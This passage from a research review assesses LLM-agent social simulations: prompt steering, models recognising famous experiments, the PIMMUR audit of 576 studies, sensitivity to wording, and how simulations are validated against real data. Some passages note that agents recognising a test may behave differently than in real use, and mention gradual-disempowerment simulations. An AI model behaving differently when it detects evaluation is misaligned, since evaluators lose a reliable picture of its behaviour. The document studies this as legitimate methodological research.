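Another approach is to change the prompt. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) tests ClaimSim, a method that made the answers more varied. With GPT-4o-mini, the distance from the real distribution fell from 0.70 to 0.47 on questions about religion but rose from 0.63 to 0.96 on politics. Ziaei had GPT-4o state the probability of each answer to the question about wife-beating, then drew answers at random using those probabilities. This restored the spread but lowered accuracy by 12 points, as one would expect from the example of the 60 and the 40.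 In a long simulation, though, an agent that draws each decision independently could defend an opinion one day and reject it the next for no reason.

Mixing models helps somewhat. When Ziaei took 5% of the answers from a second, much less accurate model, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and in Nigeria from 0.13 to 0.36. The overall match to the human distribution improved slightly, so the added variety was not all error. But mixing also adds differences that come from the models rather than the personas. Roytburg and Ippolito ran 214 small social networks, moved personas from one model to another and counted comments. With four models in the network, the model behind an agent explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 5.6%. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small than when it ran on gpt-oss-20b. In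 a simulation meant to represent people, this would divide the agents into hidden groups that don't exist in the real population.

Tuning on human data has had mixed results. It made Ziaei's model more accurate but less varied. A different training method rewarded a smaller model for giving answers that were common in a respondent's country. This cut the ratio to 0.21, because the surest way to earn the reward is to give the most common answer every time. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), tuning brought variances closer to the human ones. But a statistical test still distinguished the simulated answers from the real ones on 21 of 22 questions for one tuned model and on all 22 for the other, compared with 20 for the untuned model.

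The most encouraging case is Centaur, a version of Llama tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues report that it kept the base model's ability to represent divided opinion. But its overall score was only 8.54, compared with 16.56 for the same base model with ordinary instruction tuning.

Forcing the agents to differ may turn them into caricatures. Pham and colleagues gave models six risk personas, from very cautious to very bold, and moving from one end to the other raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to play, and the most and least cautious groups differed by about five points. A GPT-5.4-nano population split evenly between cautious and bold personas would have an average near the human one and plenty of variance. But nearly every agent would play either safe or Unsafe almost all the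 time, and the population would lack the people in the middle, who react to what their rival just did.

### When the agents really are alike

These remedies assume that the agents represent people, but in an AI-population experiment they represent AI systems. If companies one day let copies of GPT-5-nano make their development decisions, the model's uniform caution would be a finding about that world, as would a Gemini model's uniform aggression if companies used that model instead.

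Uniformity can be dangerous even when each agent is fairly reliable. Suppose 100 agents each fail on one day in 100, so that an average of one fails per day. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they all run on one model and fail on the same inputs, all 100 fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. Similarly, like the narrow crowd in the threshold example, copies of one model that all sell a share at nearly the same price would hold it through small falls and then sell together.

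Hammond and colleagues point out that developers train their models on much of the same data, and may increasingly train them on text that other models wrote, which could make shared failures worse. Buying models from several suppliers might then protect a user less than it appears to. It is unclear how often models share failures in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes correlated failures among the risks of multi-agent systems, but describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited.

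Roytburg and Ippolito took their personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The hidden class system in their networks also means something different for such a platform, where it would matter a good deal if the choice of model decided whose posts attracted replies. Agents on gpt-oss-20b were the most commented-on group in 21 of the 24 networks with four models, and their advantage was nearly twice as large as in networks with three. An experimenter who wants to learn about a platform like this should copy the mixture of models that its users run, however uniform or lopsided it is.

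## How prompts and the model's own knowledge can produce the result

Agents may behave alike because they share a model or because the researcher told them to. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) simulated a population exposed to fake news. In the prompt, they told every agent that humans often show confirmation bias and added, "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". Belief in the news then spread. The researchers reported this as something that emerged among the agents, although they had written a good part of it into every agent's prompt.

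Even when the prompt does not ask for a particular result, a model may recognise a famous experiment and give the response the literature leads it to expect, because its training text includes psychology textbooks and decades of journal articles. The outcome alone would not show whether the agents had influenced each other or had each repeated what the model learned in training.

### Good subjects

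Psychologists have long had this problem with people. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) reports that acquaintances who were asked for a favour and then told to do five push-ups typically asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment and were told the same typically asked "Where?" Orne argued that volunteers want the study to succeed, so they look for its hypothesis and tend to behave in ways that support it, mostly without realising. He called the cues that reveal the hypothesis demand characteristics. In one of his studies, only subjects who could state what the experimenter expected showed the effect. He also suspected that very obvious cues could backfire, because subjects trying to be honest would lean the other way.

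Later evidence suggests these effects are usually modest in people. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants such cues. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a large shift towards it to a moderate shift away. Among the 2,254 participants in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), those who learned the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study but not their behaviour.

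At least one language model conforms far more often when the prompt names the experiment being replicated. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person has to match the lengths of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors about 37% of the time. When the prompt presented the task as routine group work, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the scripted majority. When the prompt described it as a replication of the Asch experiment, the model followed the majority in 83.3% of trials, stating the correct answer and then overriding it. Two Llama models never or almost never followed the majority under either prompt.

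The unlabelled version used the same textbook task, so either gpt-oss did not recognise it or recognition alone did not affect its answers. The label may also have worked as an instruction, because telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment strongly hints at what to do. Other effects did not depend on the label. For example, an arbitrary number did not influence the model's estimates of known facts but almost completely determined its estimates of invented quantities. The peers in Bose's study were scripted, so these results concern single agents, not societies.

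### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* examines how common such problems are. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, traits, values or roles | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
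| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell which experiment they are in | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the result with human data, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) meet all six requirements, while 91.1% violate at least one and the rest reported too little to judge. The rates in the table exclude studies with missing information, so the true rates are probably lower. The 91.1% figure also counts a study that only lacks human data the same as one that dictates its own result. With six requirements, few studies could avoid every violation. If violations were independent of one another, the rates in the table would leave only about 4% of studies without one.

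The auditors tested whether models were unaware of what each study was investigating. They showed six models from 2026 the study's instructions, told them to forget those instructions, and asked them to identify the experiment and name the phenomenon it studied. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. They recognised about 95% of bargaining games but only a quarter of open-ended societies, though the sample included just ten of these societies.

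This question strongly hints that there is a famous experiment to identify. Orne had the opposite worry about people, who may hide what they have guessed because they don't want to spoil the study. Because of that hint, the 65.2% measures how often a model can name the experiment when asked. An agent in the middle of a simulation may never make the connection, or may make it and still respond to its immediate situation.

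An earlier pilot by the same team found a recognition rate of 50.8% with older models such as GPT-4o. *The PIMMUR Principles* concludes from the increase that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. This is plausible, but the pilot covered 39 papers selected differently, so both the models and the experiments changed between the two tests. Newer models may also have read some of the audited papers during training. Running the old and new models on the same prompts would separate these explanations.

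The six models also judged whether each prompt steered the agents, and flagged 50.6% of the prompts. GPT-5.6-Terra flagged 72% and Gemini-3.7-Flash 27%, so the result depends heavily on which model is the judge. The auditors compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.49 and a range of 0.24 to 0.61. The models tended to mistake personality descriptions for steering, so the true share of steered prompts could be lower. Language models also screened the papers for inclusion, and there they agreed with human reviewers much more closely, with a kappa of 0.91.

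### Deleting one instruction

The auditors then reproduced five published simulations and changed the features they objected to. The two cleanest cases involve a single instruction.

For the fake news study, the auditors ran 30 GPT-3.5 agents for 20 rounds. Two agents started with a false story, and in each round every agent talked to three others and updated its opinion. With the sentence about confirmation bias in the prompt, 56.1% of agents believed the story at the end. Without it, 32.8% did. These are averages over six stories with three runs each, and results varied widely between runs. The gap was still 16 points after the auditors reworded the prompts, so it was not due to one particular phrasing. When they instead told agents to favour information that contradicted their beliefs, the results were closer to those from the neutral prompt than to those from the original prompt.

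This is good evidence that the instruction caused much of the spread, but it does not show that the neutral version is more like a human population, since people have confirmation bias. Without the instruction, agents often used what the model had learned in training to reject scientific rumours, such as one about hurricanes at the equator. The neutral prompt removed a human bias but left the agents with knowledge that many people lack. *The PIMMUR Principles* allows researchers to build in a trait when they want to study how a population with that trait would behave. On that reading, Liu, Chen and colleagues could have kept their prompt if they had presented confirmation bias as an assumption.

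The telephone game is a less obvious case of steering. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 15 agents to pass a message along in their own words "as accurately as possible". The auditors ran 100 chains with that phrase, 100 without it and 100 with "as inaccurately as possible". Messages lost their meaning significantly faster without the request for accuracy. Chains without the request did not differ significantly from the deliberately inaccurate ones, though a real difference may exist (P = 0.079).

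The audit's introduction lists the decay of messages among the behaviours that vanish or reverse under its principles, but in its own results the decay got stronger and the accuracy disappeared. The original phrase may also not have been a flaw, because people who play the game usually try to repeat the message correctly. The effect of those four words would be a useful result for anyone building a chain of AI agents, such as the one Hammond and colleagues used to rewrite news articles repeatedly.

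### Changing several things at once

The other three reproductions are harder to interpret. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, which predicts that relationships among three people settle into arrangements without tension, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompt gave an agent its opinions of two others, J and K, and J's opinion of K, then asked whether its new opinion of J would be positive or negative. In the redesign, agents had personalities, talked to each other and described their opinions freely, and a program classified them as positive or negative. The auditors ran each version 640 times on Llama 3 70B, and the share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% with the original prompt to 34.4% with the redesign.

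Some agents in the original version cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. This is better evidence that the agents recognised the theory than a different model's answer to a later question, because it comes from the agents being studied. In the redesign, an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the problem and stayed friends with both.

The auditors also made the changes in steps to see which ones mattered. Interaction alone had a negligible effect. Introducing varied profiles reduced the share of balanced outcomes by 14 percentage points, and introducing the unawareness condition reduced it by 26, about as much as the whole redesign. *The PIMMUR Principles* takes this as evidence that the original agents were largely reproducing the theory. (It calls the steps incremental, so the 26 points may include the effect of the profiles.)

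But the unawareness condition also removed information. Agents were no longer told how the other two felt about each other and had to infer it from a group conversation. An agent that has to guess whether J dislikes K will find it harder to balance the triangle, even if its model has never encountered Heider's theory. A cleaner test would still tell agents who likes whom and disguise only the theory. Bose did something similar by replacing Asch's lines with invented symbols. With the label still in place, gpt-oss's conformity fell from 83.3% to 39.2%.

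In the herding study by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), an agent received a multiple-choice question and a list of other agents' answers. In the redesign, the agent had to find out what the others thought through conversation. Across 2,152 questions on GPT-4o-mini, the odds that an agent would switch to the others' answer were 1.54 times as high with the list as with conversation. For example, if 40% switched after conversation, about 51% would switch with the list. Herding was weaker with conversation but did not generally disappear. How realistic the list is depends on the setting, because people on a shopping site or a social network often see a count of what others chose.

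The last case gives the audit's argument the least support. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) added agents to a network one at a time and let each choose friends after seeing how many friends everyone else had. A few agents became extremely well connected, as happens in many real networks. The auditors hid the friend counts and had each newcomer talk to every existing member before choosing up to three friends. The same broad pattern appeared. The exponent that describes how quickly agents become rarer as their number of friends rises was 1.90 in the original and 2.13 in the redesign, a difference well within the margin of error. The redesign also did not need the name shuffling that the original had needed to stop agents from favouring certain names.

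The redesigned network had only 300 members because the number of conversations grows with the square of the population. A run with 300 members needs about 45,000 conversations, and one with the original 2,500 would need more than 3 million. A small network is a weak test of the pattern's exact shape, but the auditors' broader claim that collective effects often vanish doesn't apply here.

The auditors chose the five cases from studies that had released their code, claimed to resemble human behaviour and already violated minimal control or unawareness, so the five are not a random sample. They show that these flaws can change a result, but not in how many of the 576 studies they would do so. At least four of the five ran on models from 2023 and 2024, whereas the recognition test used models from 2026.

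### Knowing a game and playing it

The most direct argument that models may recognize an experiment concerns the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each pick a name, gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Populations of language-model agents settled on a shared name without central coordination. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave the rules to 14 models and asked whether they recalled anything from social science. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked, but fewer could predict how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that researchers cannot tell whether a convention formed spontaneously or followed the published literature.

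Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who had run the original experiment, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked the models how many players there were, and every answer was two. The strategy the models gave for two players was to keep using the first name that succeeded. If agents had done this, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would have had trouble agreeing. The literature also doesn't specify which name should win. Yet some populations favoured names for which individual agents had shown no preference, and small groups of committed agents could overturn an established choice.

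The reply is convincing about which name wins and how a minority can change it. It is less convincing about why agents repeat a successful choice, because they would behave the same way whether they inferred this strategy from the payoffs or recalled it from a textbook. This ambiguity matters a good deal for claims about how people form conventions, but hardly matters for an AI-population experiment, because deployed agents would have similar training. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game partly because prior knowledge does not settle its outcome. When they informally tested models on the ultimatum game, a well-known bargaining experiment, most models generated explanations that attributed their choices to the existing literature.

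### Wording, bullet points and line breaks

Even a prompt that neither steers nor reveals the experiment can affect the result through its wording. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured this by having Llama 2 and Llama 3 agents imitate a mathematical model whose correct output they could calculate. In this model, agent *i* has an opinion *xᵢ* between −1 and 1 and updates it to

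*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = average of *xⱼ*(*t*) over all neighbours *j* with |*xᵢ*(*t*) − *xⱼ*(*t*)| ≤ ε.

Suppose an agent at 0.2 has neighbours at 0.6, 0.4 and −0.9, and ε is 0.5. The agent ignores the neighbour at −0.9 and moves to 0.5, the average of the other two. In the language-model version, each number became a post about free markets and planned economies. The agent read its neighbours' posts and wrote its new view, and another prompt converted that view back into a number.

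With the original prompts, 20 Llama 2 agents on a fully connected network ended up on the wrong side of the issue in 11.8% of updates. After Ju and colleagues reworded one question, the figure was 44.0%. This was the largest increase among four networks, whose average error rate rose from about 13% to 28%. The reworded question was in the prompt that read the agents' opinions, not in the one that drove the agents. In all four networks, agents listened to almost everybody, which pulls opinions towards neutral, where Ju and colleagues found the reading of opinions least reliable. Much of the increase may therefore have come from the measurement rather than the simulated society. Without a reference model, a researcher would not have noticed an error in either one.

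Removing line breaks and apostrophes usually had little effect. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the average error changed by no more than 0.3 on a scale from −5 to 5. The largest change reduced the error from 2.1 to 1.2.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The persona always described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but it was written as prose, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the prose. The corresponding gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

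Other choices made little difference. Changing the format of the game's history shifted cooperation by less than 10 points in most cases. In a separate simulation of a social network with 100 agents, neither the length of the agents' memory nor how often they were active significantly affected how much they interacted with like-minded agents. It would have been hard to predict from the prompts alone that bullet points would matter so much more than memory.

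A gap of 76 points makes the cooperation rate meaningless if the players stand in for people, since reformatting a person's biography doesn't change how they negotiate. But the gap is an important finding if the players represent AI agents that companies might deploy, because two firms could give their agents the same goals in different formats and get opposite behaviour.

### Checks that researchers can run

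Under the test for neutral prompts in *The PIMMUR Principles*, a sentence is steering if the simulation could still run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. Researchers can check this by deleting the sentence, and then by reversing it as the auditors did with fake news. If the outcome follows the instruction in both directions, the study has mostly measured how well the model obeys.

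A recognition check should use the same model as the simulation and begin with an open question about how the model interprets the task. The check is more informative if researchers also follow Orne's suggestion and compare each subject's guess at the hypothesis with that subject's behavior. If runs produce the same result whether or not agents mention the theory, recognition is probably not causing it. Disguising the experiment with new names may not be enough, since Barrie and Törnberg expect models to recognize it anyway. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, because that text should contain nothing about later experiments. It would also contain nothing about smartphones or social media, which limits what the agents could simulate.

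Experiments on AI populations can also be spoiled if the agents recognise the test, although steering usually doesn't spoil them. If agents behave differently when they recognise a test, their behaviour in the laboratory poorly predicts their behaviour in real use. Simulations of gradual disempowerment may be especially vulnerable, because newer models were probably trained on text about the hypothesis and could reproduce what it describes.

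To check whether wording affects the result, researchers can write several versions of each prompt, vary the format and repeat the experiment on models from different companies. Ye and colleagues propose an audit card on which researchers state their claim, list in advance the changes they will test and report which ones altered the result. They would require more checks for policy advice than for an exploratory study. Testing four wordings on three models with 30 runs each, for example, takes 360 runs, which is practical for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A single run of the million-user simulation in OASIS took up to a week, so its builders would have to test the wording on small populations, without knowing whether a large population is equally sensitive to it.

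## How a simulation is tested against a real society

Checks on steering, recognition and wording catch results that come from the prompt, but they can't establish that a simulation resembles the society it represents. Researchers test that resemblance in four ways, which are easy to confuse.

| Test | Question | Example from a simulated social network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the program do what its designers meant? | Do posts from followed accounts reach the feed? |
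| Individual accuracy | Does an agent act like the person it represents? | Does it repost what that user reposted? |
| Collective fit | Does the overall pattern match real data? | Are the discussion threads as long as real ones? |
| Intervention test | Does the simulation predict the effect of a change? | Does a new feed alter behaviour as much as it did on the real platform? |

Verification needs no data about people. Regmi and colleagues did it by having their software balance the town's accounts after every simulated hour. The other three tests are forms of validation, and passing one doesn't mean a simulation will pass another. For example, agents built from interviews predict a person's survey answers fairly well, but Park and colleagues did not let those agents talk to each other. A simulation can also get the totals right with agents that don't resemble real people, if the agents'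 errors cancel out.

### One curve, two explanations

Suppose 5% of households own a heat pump, and ownership then rises to 28% after four years, 51% after six and 89% after ten. One model explains this by imitation. If *F* is the share of households that own a pump, the share grows at a yearly rate of

0.5 × *F* × (1 − *F*).

Growth is slow at first because there are few owners to copy, and slow at the end because few households are left to persuade.

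In another model, households ignore their neighbours. The price falls by the same amount every year, and each household buys a pump once the price drops below what the pump is worth to it. If these valuations follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, this model produces exactly the same curve. A researcher with only the ownership figures could calibrate either model on the first five years and successfully validate it on the next five.

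Suppose the government first gives free pumps to another 10% of households, chosen at random from those without one. In the imitation model, ownership rises from 15% to 57% after four years. In the price model it reaches only 36%, because the free pumps lead nobody else to buy one and about a quarter of the recipients would have bought one by then anyway. Although the two models match on past ownership, their predictions under this policy differ by 21 percentage points.

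This is why the intervention test matters most for policy. A policy changes the system, and a good fit to the old system may not show which mechanism will respond to the change. Finding out requires evidence from a place where something did change, such as a town that gave pumps away. Piao and colleagues had a little evidence of this kind for their simulated basic income, which moved spending and depression scores in the same directions as a real trial did.

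### What 35 studies compared

The journal version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), examines how researchers have tested simulations with language-model agents. They searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, in March 2025 and found 209 papers, then followed up the reference lists of the relevant ones. They kept 35 studies that aim to reproduce human social behaviour with several interacting agents. One person classified all the studies, with no independent check.

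Fourteen studies relied mainly on comparison with well-known social patterns, twelve on the judgement of people or language models, and twelve on data from people, such as Twitter posts or experimental results. Some studies had more than one main method. About half included some objective comparison with evidence from outside the model, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models.

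Fifteen of the 35 studies relied solely on what the review calls subjective assessments. These include ratings of how believable the agents seem and loose comparisons with known behaviour, so later papers are nearly right when they sometimes describe the studies as resting on plausibility alone. In one study, agents in a simulated epidemic stayed at home, much as people did during COVID-19. This resemblance is weak evidence, because the language model was trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19. In the worst cases, a language model judged the plausibility of its own output.

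Objective data may not help validate a simulation if they measure the wrong thing. The review's standard is operational validity, meaning that the output is accurate enough for the model's intended purpose. If the purpose is to study how a feed algorithm affects users, a realistic writing style is little evidence that the simulation is valid. Researchers would have to check how agents share posts, form ties and respond to what they see.

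Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make the old problem worse for reasons beyond their opacity and the risk that they repeat published findings. The same prompt may produce different replies, models tend to stereotype social groups, and their behaviour can become erratic in situations unlike their training data. The risk of erratic behaviour is a serious problem for studying structural risk, because a society in which AI does most of the work would be unlike the training data.

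Most of the reviewed studies reported a single run, and cost is one likely reason. Larooij and Törnberg price a simulation of 100 agents that each have ten short exchanges in each of 100 steps. In June 2025, one run would have cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model or $100 on the larger GPT-4.1. Testing ten values of two settings, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs, which comes to $5,000 or $100,000. (The review puts the larger sum at half a million dollars, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

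The review covers an early period, but the studies that the PIMMUR audit could judge run to May 2026, and most of them still made no comparison with human data.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* and regard the method's problems as tractable. They define a simulation as the use of language models to generate accurate and verifiable data that researchers can treat like data from human subjects, so the agents don't have to interact. Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies whose agents act in isolation, including the silicon samples of Argyle and colleagues and the interview agents of 2024. The two groups are therefore partly judging different studies, and the evidence is much better for isolated agents than for interacting ones.

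The best evidence on how well simulations match real people comes from survey experiments. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message in favour of vaccination, others don't, and the difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of the message. A team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar collected 70 such experiments with almost 120,000 American participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of hypothetical respondents, with and without each message, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

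GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones, and it was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall can't explain it. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues from the same project, reports a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. The correlation was lower for a second collection of much larger studies, though still comparable to that of pooled experts.

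In a commentary on the published study, the economist Bickley stresses that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its predictions often showed which of two messages would work better, but not whether the difference was trivial or large. Combining its predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone, which suggests using the model to choose what to test on people.

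Tests on other collections of experiments gave similar results. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which study people in real-world settings. Accuracy was lower for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the models may have already seen some of the results. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual responses from 210 past experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies they had not seen.

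Results are less encouraging for interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. According to *The AI interviewer*, a paper on a related use of language models, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A simulated society would contain many interactions, such as a message that works on young people but backfires on their parents.

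Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated deliberating groups as well as individuals. They used GPT-4o to simulate the participants in three foreign policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues had run with people and published in 2022. Participants decided alone, in a group of equals, or as a leader with advisers. In one experiment, they chose a response to an epidemic after reading about either lives saved or lives lost. When participants decided alone, the simulated and human effects matched in all three experiments, meaning that both were positive, both negative or both indistinguishable from zero. In groups, the effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons.

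Five out of six is weak evidence that simulated groups deliberate like real ones. Guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. Among the human participants, group discussion also did not significantly weaken the biases that individuals showed, so a model that predicted those biases and ignored the discussion might have scored just as well.

### From a survey to a society

In a survey experiment, the researcher decides who sees the message, each participant answers once, and no answer affects anybody else. If a simulation overestimates the response by a factor of two, the error stays that size. In a society, people who respond to a message pass it on, so the same error can change the kind of outcome, such as whether the message spreads widely or dies out.

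Suppose 100 people in a city of a million take up a new belief, and each convert persuades 0.6 others on average. The 100 persuade 60, who persuade 36, and so on, and the belief dies out after about

100 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 250

people have adopted it. If a simulation doubles the effect of persuasion, each convert persuades 1.2 others at first. The belief then spreads until it starts to run out of people to convert. With random contacts it reaches about 31% of the city, or roughly 310,000 people. The simulation could have ranked every message correctly by its persuasiveness and still have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

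Societies are also harder to learn from. Ashokkumar's team could test GPT-4's predictions against hundreds of effects, each measured in a fresh sample of people, but no comparable archive exists of countries that introduced the same policy from the same starting point. A survey takes minutes, while a policy takes effect over years, during which people hear about it late, find ways round it and change how they vote. Success with survey experiments is good evidence about individual responses, which a simulated society needs, but the rules that connect those responses need separate evidence.

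### A forum and its copy

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, made one of the more serious attempts to test collective fit. They simulated v/technology, a forum on the Reddit-like site Voat where users posted links about subjects such as privacy, electric cars and big technology companies. The agents ran on Dolphin Mistral 24B, a model without the usual safety training, because ordinary chatbots are too polite for such a forum. Each agent had a short persona with a right-wing leaning, some interests and a tendency towards toxic language. It had no memory of its own and saw at most three earlier items when it opened a thread.

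Tomašević and colleagues set the simulation's population growth, turnover and activity using ten 30-day samples from the real forum. They then ran it 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the results with 30 separate samples. Running it repeatedly is a clear improvement on the usual single run.

| Measure, per 30 days | Simulation | Voat | Confidence intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
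| New threads | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Different users | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Users active each day | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
| Users in the largest connected group | 406 | 414 | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | No |
| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 | No |
| Mean toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.119 | No |
| Clustering of contacts | 0.017 | 0.004 | No |
| Share of the largest group in its core | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |

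The first three matches are the least informative, because the researchers had tuned the simulation to the same quantities from other months. The forum also varied a lot from month to month, so the intervals are wide and overlap is easier to achieve. Tomašević and colleagues describe the results as coarse-scale agreement. The match on the size of the largest connected group is more informative, because that size was not a calibration target.

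The simulation differed from Voat in who talked to whom. Voat had a small core of users, about 22 on average, who were closely tied to everyone else, while the simulation had a loose core of about 80. Its agents also returned less often to someone they had already talked to, as one would expect of agents with no memory. On Voat, the most active 1% of users typically started 30.4% of the threads, compared with 5.1% in the simulation, where no agent could take more than ten actions in a round. A moderator who used the simulation to predict the effect of banning that 1% would expect to lose about one thread in 20, but the real forum would initially lose almost one in three.

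The average toxicity hides larger errors that partly cancel out. Opening posts were nearly four times as toxic in the simulation as on Voat, while comments were less toxic. Agents with more toxic personas did write more toxic posts, as intended. This verifies that the persona setting works, but doesn't show whether the researchers set it correctly.

Almost all of the simulated topics (99.6%) had a counterpart on Voat, but the links came from Voat, and the researchers had given the agents interests in the same subjects. The percentage also doesn't account for Voat topics missing from the simulation, so a simulation that discussed only electric cars could score 100%.

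Tomašević and colleagues did not run an intervention test, but they suggest using the simulated forum to try out different feeds and moderation rules. The example of the banned users is a reason to correct the distribution of activity before trying these out.

### Forecasting AI policy

The PolicyCast dataset comes closer to an intervention test because every case is a policy decision. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, assembled 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. For each policy, a language model receives evidence dated before the decision and predicts whether the policy will pass, which groups it will affect (chipmakers, for example) and whether each group will benefit or suffer. The separation by date is imperfect. Le and colleagues checked 50 policies and confirmed 289 earlier events in the sources, but 229 came from analyses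 published after the bill, whose writers may have chosen those events with hindsight.

Le and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on policies from before 2024 and tested it on later ones. Their main results use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses true cases or adds false ones. The trained model scored 0.62 for identifying the affected groups and 0.85 for identifying benefit or harm. The best of the much larger models that relied on a prompt alone scored at least 0.17 lower on both.

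Another experiment used the same model in two ways, either with a single prompt asking about all 34 types of stakeholder or with a separate agent making the prediction for each type. The single prompt did better with all three models tested, by 0.07 to 0.12 on benefit or harm. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02, and 20 rounds of messages brought no consistent improvement in a smaller test. The single prompt also did better with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, so knowledge of later events can't fully explain its advantage.

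Le and colleagues did not compare the trained model directly with a group of agents, so the two findings have to be considered separately. The agents were also forecasters who divided up a question, rather than workers or firms living through the policy's consequences in a simulated economy. The result suggests that more agents and more conversation do not necessarily improve a forecast, but it does not cover longer simulations.

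A group of agents scored highest at predicting whether a bill would pass. Le and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for bills that passed and bills that failed, so guessing scores 0.50. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, since Congress enacts very few bills (14 of 558 AI-related bills in recent years). A language model given the text of the bill scored 0.80, and adding earlier events raised this to 0.89. The agents scored 0.96, but they ran on models trained after 64% of the bills, so the training data may have included many of the outcomes.

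Le and colleagues also tested how the agents' conversations affected their actions. They took 121 cases in which one agent had accepted another's proposal, and restarted the recipient from the same point with different information. The recipient took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without any proposal, 35.5% with the full argument for it, and 40.5% when the prompt merely listed the action as an option. A researcher who read only the transcripts would probably have concluded that the argument had persuaded the agent. Here again, two mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and it took an intervention to distinguish them.

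The score for benefit and harm measures agreement with what analysts wrote, because another language model extracted the correct answers for the 34 stakeholder types from expert analyses. A high score therefore does not mean that a model foresaw what a policy did. Taillandier and colleagues consider precise forecasts of a policy's impact methodologically unsupported when language-model agents act without explicit rules. They object less to exploratory work, provided the pattern it finds persists with new random starts, reworded prompts and a different model.

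### Too human to explain, not human enough to replace people

Better agents might seem to be the answer, but Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, argue that realism has a cost of its own. They illustrate it with a model of how new products spread, published by Frank Bass in 1969. If *F* is the share of people who have already adopted the product, the share who adopt it next is

*f* = (*p* + *q* × *F*) × (1 − *F*),

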